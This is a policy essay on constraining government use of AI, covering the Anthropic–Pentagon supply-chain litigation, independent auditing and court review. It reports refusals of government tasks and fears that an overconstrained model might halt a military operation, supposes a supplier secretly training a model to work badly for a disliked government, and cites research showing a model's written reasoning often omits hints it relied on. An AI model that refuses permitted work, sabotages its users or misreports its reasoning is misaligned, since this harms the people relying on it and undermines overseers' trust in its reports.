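In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also considered Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She temporarily blocked all of these measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model after the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before installing it.

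Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and Hegseth had not told Congress which milder measures he had considered, although the statute requires it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

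The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the law depended on the company's actions rather than its "noble intentions", which the judges did not doubt.

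The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority still thought the company had enough influence, because it trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. They worried that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

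On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company wanted more regulation of AI. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

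Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). Republican presidents had appointed all the judges, so the split was not along party lines.

The wording of the statutes explains most of the difference between the courts. An open dispute over contract terms is hard to describe as an adversary's sabotage but easier to describe as "any person" manipulating a product. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the statutes can't fully explain the disagreement about free speech, because the same secretary made both designations on the same day, during the same dispute. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for the wider orders, which covered agencies with no role in national security and private business unrelated to the military. Fear of a faulty military model can't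 explain orders that broad.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive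 in three major cases since 2018.

If the majority's reading stands, it could also affect law-following AI. A supplier that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders restricts what the model does, and an official who wants such an order carried out may call that restriction manipulation. A legislature that requires such refusals should therefore state that complying does not make a company a supply chain risk.

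### Should a company be able to refuse?

The case for letting a company refuse government work is that some abuses are still legal. US agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant. Suppose an agency has such data on 50 million people and wants a profile of each, including where they sleep, worship and protest. If 1,000 analysts each completed five profiles a day, the job would take 10,000 working days, or about 40 years. With AI it might take weeks. Legislators had little reason to forbid something that no agency had the staff to do. Until they forbid it, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles.

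Hegseth replied that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might also object to limits set by other suppliers. A supplier whose owner opposed high taxes could forbid the tax agency to use its model to audit the rich, and one whose owner opposed abortion could forbid a health ministry to use its model to process abortion claims. If a company may overrule lawful policy because it thinks it knows better, the public has to rely on that company's judgment.

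A single supplier's refusal is more like an official's resignation than a "veto", as Hegseth called Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic declined to sell Claude for two purposes and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A refusal comes closer to a veto when no rival has a comparable model, or when a government depends so heavily on the supplier that it can't switch quickly. Hegseth allowed six months for the transition away from Claude.

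A contract is also a weak limit on a dishonest buyer. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its two limits. A bad ruler could sign such a contract, break it in secret and rely on officials not to tell the company.

### If the company is a knave too

Hume's assumption about office-holders should also apply to a company that limits what they can do. Anthropic's refusal was expensive, which is some evidence that it was sincere. But a reputation for restraint can attract customers and staff, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, joining the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Michael accused it of using the negotiations for public relations. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and even if Anthropic's present leaders are sincere, their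 successors or a rival company's leaders might not be.

A selfish supplier's most useful power would be to grant exceptions. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time for permission to exceed one of the limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any other role in military operations. But a selfish supplier with that power could approve exceptions for a president who bought more of its products and refuse them to the next president. A fixed, published limit is safer because it gives the company less to trade.

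A dishonest supplier could also secretly train its model to work badly for a government it disliked. The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to, but the general fear is reasonable. Governments should test every supplier's models, including those of companies that promise to allow all lawful uses, because a saboteur would make that promise too.

Madison's rule that no branch should control another's pay can't protect a supplier, because the government that the supplier would restrain is also its customer. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it put at most $200 million of contract money at risk, but it estimated that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. Other suppliers can make the same comparison, and trade groups told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

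The courts gave Anthropic some of the protection a supplier otherwise lacks. Lin's temporary order came within a month of the bans, so the worst of them never took full effect. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A smaller company might have given in before either court ruled.

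### Who should choose a model's values?

The executive has also tried to influence how the models it buys answer questions. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that answer truthfully and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a supplier breaks these terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

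In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must also ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and descriptions of the model. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many civilian agencies, proposed a standard clause that would let the government use AI for any lawful purpose.

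Disclosure is the best part of these rules. An auditor or a member of Congress could use the same documents to find out what a supplier had told its model to do. The demand for neutrality is riskier because the executive decides what counts as ideology. If a model advised that a welfare minister's benefit cuts were unlawful, he could complain that it was biased, and the supplier would have a financial reason to retrain it. Politicians can apply such labels broadly, as Trump did when he called Anthropic a "woke" company because of its limits on weapons and surveillance.

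The usual alternative is for the company to choose. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document it calls Claude's constitution, describing the values it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Scholars including the political economist Andrew Hall and the historian Jill Lepore have criticised company-written constitutions.

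Calling the document a constitution overstates what it can do. A constitution restrains the people in power because someone else can enforce it, but Anthropic writes Claude's constitution, trains the model on it, judges how well the training worked and can rewrite the text at any time. If the company's leaders became corrupt, they could delete the sentence about Anthropic and train the next model without it. The public cannot vote on the text or enforce it in court.

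Publishing the document is still better than keeping it secret, since outsiders can compare it with the model's behaviour and notice when the company changes the text. But Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document, so a citizen can't assume it describes the model a government uses.

Both the executive order and the company's constitution leave one party in charge of a model's values. A legislature could divide that control by requiring suppliers to publish the values they train into any model they sell to the government, while letting agencies reject a model that does its job badly. An agency that wanted a supplier to change those values would have to ask in writing and send the legislature a copy. The welfare minister could still ask for a model that approves of his cuts, but opposition legislators would see the request.

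### What would a statute settle?

A law on surveillance or autonomous weapons would bind every supplier, so an agency could not avoid it by switching from Anthropic to a competitor. It would also cover models that the government builds itself or downloads for free, where no seller can object. An elected legislature would have passed it, so Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would no longer apply.

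A statute can also define its terms after public debate. "Mass surveillance" could mean anything from reading every citizen's email to counting cars on a motorway. Congress could, for instance, require an agency to get a judge's order before using AI to combine purchased data into profiles of more than 1,000 Americans, and let people sue if an agency profiled them illegally. A contract between Anthropic and the government gives the people profiled no rights, because they are not parties to it.

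Congress could also protect suppliers that refuse openly without making the military depend on their goodwill. It could amend the 2018 supply chain law so that hidden limits always count as manipulation and limits disclosed in the supplier's contract never do. The Pentagon could still reject a product because of its limits, but it could not punish the company in its other business. In return, a supplier could not impose new limits during an operation or withdraw its model without, say, six months' notice. These rules would meet the D.C. Circuit's concern about sudden failures and restrain both selfish companies and vindictive governments.

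Legislation is slow, and even the pending defence bill may not become law. Until Congress acts, a supplier's limits on how its AI is used can at least delay an abuse and draw attention to it. If Congress considered a use of AI and expressly approved it, a company could still decline to take part, just as a person can decline a job, but it would have a much weaker claim to be defending democracy.

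## How can independent auditors inspect a government's AI?

A ban on profiling citizens achieves little if nobody can find out whether an agency obeys it. The company that supplied the AI usually can't check. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the supplier keeps no copy of what officials asked or what the model answered. Courts see only the cases that somebody brings, while auditors can look for unlawful decisions that no victim has noticed.

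### What independence requires

An auditor's independence depends on who appoints her, who can dismiss her, who pays for her office, what she may see, and whether she may publish what she finds. A bad ruler may need to control only one of these. If the welfare minister can't dismiss the auditor, he can still cut her staff from 40 to 4, or send her a summary instead of the logs. If she sees everything but may report only to him, nobody else will learn that she has found his instruction about opposition districts.

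The US federal government has two main kinds of auditor. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they inspect, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress.

| | Inspectors general | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president chooses most of those at large agencies, and the Senate confirms them | The president chooses the head after congressional leaders recommend names, and the Senate confirms |
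| Tenure | The president can dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | The head serves one 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him |
| Budget | Congress votes the money, but the president's budget office releases it | Congress votes the money |
| Access | Broad, though some department heads can stop an audit on national security grounds | A legal right to most records, though GAO may have to sue for them |
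| Publication | Reports go to the agency head and Congress, and most become public | GAO publishes most reports and sends classified ones to Congress |

On 24 January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet agencies. They received identical two-sentence emails giving "changing priorities" as the reason, according to an Associated Press report carried in AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

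Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice or the detailed, case-specific reasons for the firings (Government Executive, 2025). But she refused to reinstate them. She held that losing 30 days in office was not an irreparable injury, because Trump could send the notice, wait 30 days and lawfully fire them again.

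That reasoning makes sense for an employee's claim but misses much of what the notice is for. In 30 days an inspector could finish a report, or Congress could ask what she was working on. By the time Reyes ruled in 2025, Trump had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, according to CBS News, and the Senate had confirmed one, Cheryl Mason, at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where DOGE had used its contract tool. The case was still open in July 2026, when Reyes told both sides to prepare for a final ruling on other remedies.

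### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress might respond by letting the president fire an inspector only for misconduct, but the Supreme Court has made that much harder. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court ruled six to three that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Its reasoning covers anyone who exercises executive power on the president's behalf, which includes making binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing in the government's name.

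The majority accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it do its own work, which leaves some room for auditors. It cited an older case that treats powers of investigation and information as possibly "merely in aid of the legislative function". GAO's audits fit that description well, although the Court did not rule on GAO. An inspector general is in a weaker position because she is part of the executive branch. The Court also mentioned the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled the early government's accounts, and read Madison's 1789 proposal as leaving the president free to remove him. So a long tradition of auditing may not protect an auditor in the executive branch from removal.

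A ruling in October suggests that Congress may have little room to protect auditors from being fired. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and a statute lets the president fire its members only for cause. Judge Dabney Friedrich found that Trump had violated the statute when he fired Alvin Brown, but dismissed Brown's lawsuit because of *Slaughter*, according to RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026). The board issues binding regulations, which alone would probably have decided the case, but Friedrich also counted investigating accidents as an executive function. An AI audit office would be safest if it reported to Congress and had no power to issue rules or penalties.

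The Court's majority reasonably objected that an agency free of the president often becomes more subservient to Congress, and that the public no longer knows whom to blame. GAO is vulnerable to pressure from Congress. In 2025, while GAO was investigating whether the administration had unlawfully withheld money, the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting its budget by about half, though Congress eventually kept the budget level. Setting the budget for several years at a time would help. So would giving the minority party a legal right to request audits, since GAO currently accepts those requests only as a matter of policy.

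Being outside the executive branch also makes it harder for GAO to get records. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for his energy task force's records, and a judge dismissed the case because the head of GAO had no standing to bring it. Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue in 2017, but a lawsuit can take years and an AI system may change every month. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether any oversight body can have enough insight into the executive while staying independent of the president. In the United States, inspectors general have been better placed to see the records, while GAO has been more likely to survive publishing them.

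For now, the staff who do the auditing are harder to fire than their bosses. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a senior official's supervision. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that a district judge upheld their protection in the first case on that question since *Slaughter*. In October, Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, rejected the administration's argument that Article II allowed it to fire a federal prosecutor despite civil service law. He thought the argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system, according to *Judge* (Wagner, 2026). Higher courts could reverse both decisions.

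Congress can also regulate the agencies instead of trying to protect the inspector. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of procedure that Congress sets for agencies. Congress could therefore require every agency to log its use of AI and send GAO a copy, so that GAO would already have the evidence if a president fired an inspector general. Forethought would designate such logs as federal records.

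### What auditors examine

To inspect the housing benefit system, an auditor needs its instructions, the model version, the logs and the outcomes.

The auditor needs every dated version of the instructions, because the minister could add an order about opposition districts on Monday and delete it on Friday. She also needs the exact model that handled Rosa Lind's case to rerun the case. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so she should run it several times. If the model stops the payment in only 6 of 20 runs, Ms Lind lost her benefit partly by chance.

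The logs should record what information the system received, which tools it used, what it did and who approved it. They should also identify the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a government's AI might act online without revealing whose it is, so the victim of a hack would not know which agency to complain about.

The auditor should find out what happened to people from sources outside the AI system, such as bank records or interviews. Instructions with nothing wrong in them can still produce unlawful decisions if the model wrongly treats back pay as a permanent raise.

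The Netherlands has the best-known public test of this kind of audit. Its Court of Audit is well protected, since its members serve until retirement age and the government appoints them from a list drawn up by parliament. In 2021 the court set out a framework in *Understanding algorithms* that covers who is responsible for an algorithm, the quality of its model and data, privacy, computer security and ethics. The Dutch auditors had few guidelines to work from and also tested whether the framework was useful, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* in the journal of INTOSAI, the international body for audit offices.

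The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The algorithms ranged from a program that finds the right address for a traffic fine to one that partly automates decisions on housing benefit. One agency could not verify for itself whether its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly.

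The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the auditors chose the nine algorithms themselves after a risk analysis. That kept ministries from offering only their best systems, but it also means that the two-thirds failure rate among the nine can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms. The basic requirements mostly concern how well an agency manages its algorithm, so a well-managed program could pass and still apply an unlawful rule.

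The auditors did not assume that a bad algorithm should be turned off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left its staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

In a later audit in October 2024, the Dutch audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. Agencies had not properly assessed the dangers of about half of them, and only 5% appeared in the public register, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). A few months earlier, the data protection authority had complained that "very little has changed" since the childcare benefits scandal, as Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports.

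### How many decisions must an auditor check?

An auditor can't read a million decisions, but a fairly small random sample can be very informative. Suppose 1% of a system's decisions are unlawful. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is lawful is 0.99, and the chance that all 299 in a sample are lawful is 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times. The chance of catching at least one unlawful decision is therefore:

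1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

The same 299 decisions will do whether the system made 50,000 decisions or 5 million. What matters is how common the unlawful ones are.

| Share of decisions that are unlawful | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every unlawful decision she sees. If she recognises only half of them, checking 299 decisions gives her a 78% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%, and she needs to check 598 to get back to 95%.

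The arithmetic works only if the auditor chooses the case numbers herself. Suppose the ministry picks them, and 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions are unlawful. It can easily find 299 lawful ones to hand over, or 2,999, so a bigger sample doesn't help. If the ministry says it has lost 3 of the 299 files she chose, she should count them as failures until it proves those decisions were lawful, since it has the most reason to lose the unlawful ones.

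Missing log entries make an audit less reliable in a similar way. Suppose the system never logged 900 of the 1,000 unlawful decisions. Only 100 of the 99,100 logged decisions are now unlawful, and a random sample of 299 has about a 26% chance of including one. The auditor could do everything right and still report that she found no problems. To avoid this, she can start from the bank's list of stopped payments instead of the ministry's log. The list would show all 100,000 stopped payments, and she could first check the 900 that have no log entry.

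Random samples are bad at finding rare, deliberate abuses. If a tax agency's AI opened a million returns in a year, including those of 40 journalists who had criticised the president, a random sample of 299 returns would have only about a 1.2% chance of including any of the journalists' returns. The auditor would do better to search the whole log for every return that somebody requested by name. Tips can also help her decide where to look, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI tools could give officials an anonymous, untraceable way to send them.

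### The double black box

Military and intelligence systems are the hardest to audit. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the problem the "double black box", a term Rozenshtein borrows. The inner box is the AI, whose designers can't fully explain how it reaches its results. The outer box is government secrecy. Congress depends on the executive for classified information, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court.

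Speed makes both black boxes, government secrecy and the AI's own opacity, harder to inspect. In Rozenshtein's imagined example, a foreign AI probes the US electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning. An American system detects the probe in 30 milliseconds, selects a counterattack and disrupts the other country's air defences within three minutes. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders from the television news.

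Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than the model's complexity. An auditor can see what information a model had, run it again with one fact changed, and check whether anyone had authorised the attack, all without understanding every calculation inside the model. The Dutch auditors concluded that an algorithm "does not have to be a black box", though they mostly studied simpler programs. But auditors can't use any of these methods if they are denied access.

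A government could give auditors security clearances. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and access to classified systems, and Forethought wants to expand GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security. Rozenshtein admits that inspectors may come to side with the agency they inspect, and that a government could use classification to exempt its AI from audits. After *Slaughter*, GAO looks better placed to do this work. Congress would need to write GAO's access into law, because otherwise the president could deny its auditors clearances.

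Cleared auditors also lose some of their right to publish. They could keep part of it by releasing numbers without details, for example that they had examined 299 strikes and 4 lacked the required approval. Voters would then know that something was wrong, while an enemy would learn almost nothing.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An auditor also has to know that nobody has rewritten the log. A program can compute a short code, called a hash, from any file, and changing even a comma in the file produces a different code. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If an official deletes entry 3,000, the hash stored in entry 3,001 no longer matches the entry before it.

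The official could recompute every later entry to hide the gap. To prevent this, the ministry has to send the newest hash to the auditor and a court every hour, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the hashes they hold. A hash reveals nothing about the cases, so even an intelligence agency could send one safely. Somebody outside the ministry should also keep a copy of the log, because a hash can show that the log has changed but can't restore what the official deleted.

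This method can't detect an action that the system never logged, or an entry that was false from the start. A stricter design would allow an action only if it had been logged. For example, the bank could refuse to stop Ms Lind's payment unless the ministry's order came with a receipt from the log.

An agency can also use cryptography to show that it applied the same rule to everyone, as Joshua Kroll and colleagues describe in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The agency first publishes a code that commits it to one rule without revealing the rule. With each decision, it then issues a mathematical proof that applying this rule to the person's file gave that result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule or the file, so the welfare minister could no longer apply a secret second rule to opposition districts.

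But Robodebt would have passed this test, because the department applied the same averaging formula to everyone. The proofs would have confirmed hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. Someone independent still has to read the rule and decide whether it is lawful before the agency commits to it. The method suits a simple rule such as an income limit. Proving what a large language model did is possible in principle, but it takes much longer than running the model.

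### Can AI audit AI?

If a ministry's AI agents take millions of actions a day, only another AI could read all the logs. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create records automatically. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an AI could audit secret systems without revealing sensitive information. The auditing AI might, for instance, run inside a classified network and send Congress only its findings.

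The reasoning a model writes out before answering does not always accurately explain why it gave that answer. In 2025 Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. When its Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Auditors should therefore give more weight to records of what a system did than to its explanation.

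An AI auditor may also make the same mistakes as the system it inspects. Suppose the ministry's model makes 1,000 mistakes and the auditor's model catches 90% of the ones it can recognise. If it can recognise them all, it misses 100. If the two models share a misunderstanding that causes 400 of the mistakes, the auditor misses those 400 and 10% of the other 600, for a total of 460.

Shared mistakes appear to be common among AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. It is sensible for an auditor to buy its model from a different supplier than the government's, but that doesn't make the two models' errors independent.

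Human auditors can measure how many unlawful decisions the AI misses by planting test cases. If they hide 200 unlawful decisions in the records and the AI finds 150, it is catching about 75% of that kind. They should also check a random sample of the decisions the AI passed, since the planted cases only include the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought of.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these requirements law for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The system that stopped Ms Lind's payments would almost certainly count as high-risk.

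An authority that uses such a system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it, with the power to step in. Before first using it, the authority must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator. It must also register the system in an EU database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can demand the documents they need.

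Keeping records for six months is too short for many audits. Robodebt ran for about four years before the government admitted it was unlawful, and the Dutch parents were still fighting over allowances from years earlier. Other laws may require an agency to keep its records for longer, but a legislature worried about bad rulers should not rely on that. The Act also lets each country decide how far regulators may fine public authorities, so a government can exempt its own ministries from the main penalty.

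Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems they were already using into compliance. Its bans on a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

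The Act does not cover AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body runs it, so a system that the police also use for ordinary crime is still covered. A bad ruler could try to escape the Act by moving a surveillance system to the intelligence service and calling its targets a security threat. A national audit office with security-cleared staff could still inspect that system if its country's law gave it access.

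## Can courts review decisions made with AI?

An auditor who finds 300 wrongly stopped payments can report them to the legislature, but usually only a court can make the ministry pay. A court can help Rosa Lind only if six conditions are met, and AI can interfere with each of them.

| What the court needs | How AI can get in the way |
|---|---|
| A person who knows the system affected her | The government can score or search millions of people without telling them |
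| A decision to challenge | The software produces only a score, and somebody else acts on it |
| Reasons | Nobody may know why a model reached its result, or a model may write plausible reasons afterwards |
| Evidence | The supplier claims a trade secret, or the agency claims that disclosure would help cheats |
| Time | An AI agent can finish the job before a judge has read the papers |
| An order that the ministry obeys | The ministry can change the software for the people who sued and for nobody else |

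### Finding someone who can sue

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), officials could link 17 categories of records from different agencies and give people points for signs of possible fraud. Anyone who scored above a cut-off could be the subject of a "risk report", which the ministry could keep for two years. The law did not require the government to tell people that it had processed their data or made a risk report about them.

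Two writers sued, but the court dismissed their claims at the first step because they offered no facts connecting SyRI to their own lives, although the system's secrecy made such facts very hard to get. The case survived because Dutch law also lets civil society groups sue, and four of them had. American law is stricter about who can sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who challenged a surveillance law, because they could not show that the government would intercept their messages.

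Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can review some laws before officials have used them. Its decision *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) dealt with challenges to two state laws that let the police link separate databases and search them for connections between people, including people not suspected of anything. The Hamburg police had never used this power. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) explains that the Hesse police used theirs thousands of times a year, with an adapted version of Palantir's program Gotham.

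The court applied a proportionality test, under which the police need stronger grounds the more they can learn about someone. The two laws set almost no limits on data or methods, and would have allowed self-learning AI to predict who might be dangerous. For powers that broad, the court required at least an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life or liberty, but the laws demanded less. It struck down Hamburg's provision at once. Hesse could keep using its own until the end of September 2023 on strict conditions, including a written justification for each use.

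The court also judged the laws by what they permitted, even though the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. This approach suits a constitution designed for bad rulers, because a law can outlast both the officials who promised to use it carefully and the software they had in mind.

The ruling did not end the practice. Bäuerle counts nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the security agencies' data powers in which the court also asked for improvements instead of banning the tool, and he describes a wave of new laws since 2023. North Rhine-Westphalia now allows self-learning systems and the training of AI on police data. Its data protection commissioner, Bettina Gayk, doubts that this is constitutional and complains that legislators ignored her objections, according to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse in NRW* (2026). The German Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which won the 2023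 case, argues that the new laws still fall short. It filed complaints against Hesse in 2024 and Bavaria in 2025. Both complaints are still pending, according to DW, so a legislature can evidently rewrite a power faster than the court can review it.

### When is a score a decision?

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered who had decided to refuse a woman a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent the lender a negative assessment of her. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, such as the lender, made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know the factors or their weights.

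EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the court also read the right as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

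The same reasoning could apply to a ministry where an official signs whatever the software recommends. A claimant would have to prove that officials draw strongly on the software. Agreement alone is weak proof, since officials should usually agree with a good system. A judge could instead ask for a test in which officials are given 100 deliberately wrong stoppages to review. If they approve 95 of them, the software is making the decisions.

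A large exception to the prohibition lets a country authorise automated decisions by law if the law includes suitable safeguards. The rule therefore restrains an agency that automates on its own initiative much more than a ruler whose parliamentary majority can pass such a law. Judges can still examine whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Who loses when the formula is secret?

Courts have given different answers when nobody outside a company or agency can check a formula.

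In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year sentence given by a judge who had received a report with a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the program rated him a high risk for reoffending. The company would not reveal how it weighted the factors, which Loomis argued violated his due process right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court disagreed, partly because he could check his own answers and the public records used in the score, and partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports must warn judges of the program's limitations. Such warnings help only a little, because judges can't tell how far to discount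 a score if they don't know how it is wrong.

The next year, teachers in Houston had more success challenging the software their school district used to rate them. The district wanted to dismiss teachers with low scores, which a private company's software calculated from their pupils' test results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores without the company's secret code. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one person's score, because a new calculation might change everyone else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that the teachers might have no meaningful way to challenge a mistake that could make them lose their jobs. He sent their due process claim to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. He reasoned that the company could keep its formula secret, but that if this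 made a fair process impossible, the district would have to give up the policy. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

The Hague court reached a similar result in the SyRI case. It asked whether the law fairly balanced fighting fraud against the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government should use new technology against it. But the government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not verify how the model worked or whether the law guarded well enough against bias. Because SyRI could process so much data and relied on risk profiles, the court saw a risk that it would link people to fraud for being poor or having an immigrant background. Officials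 had used SyRI only in "problem" districts, which the court did not consider unlawful in itself. The court struck down the SyRI provisions but did not order the government to reveal the models.

In Wisconsin the software's secrecy counted against the defendant, while in Houston and The Hague it counted against the government. The second approach is better for a constitution designed for bad rulers, because the government, unlike a claimant, chooses the software and can insist on a product that a court can inspect.

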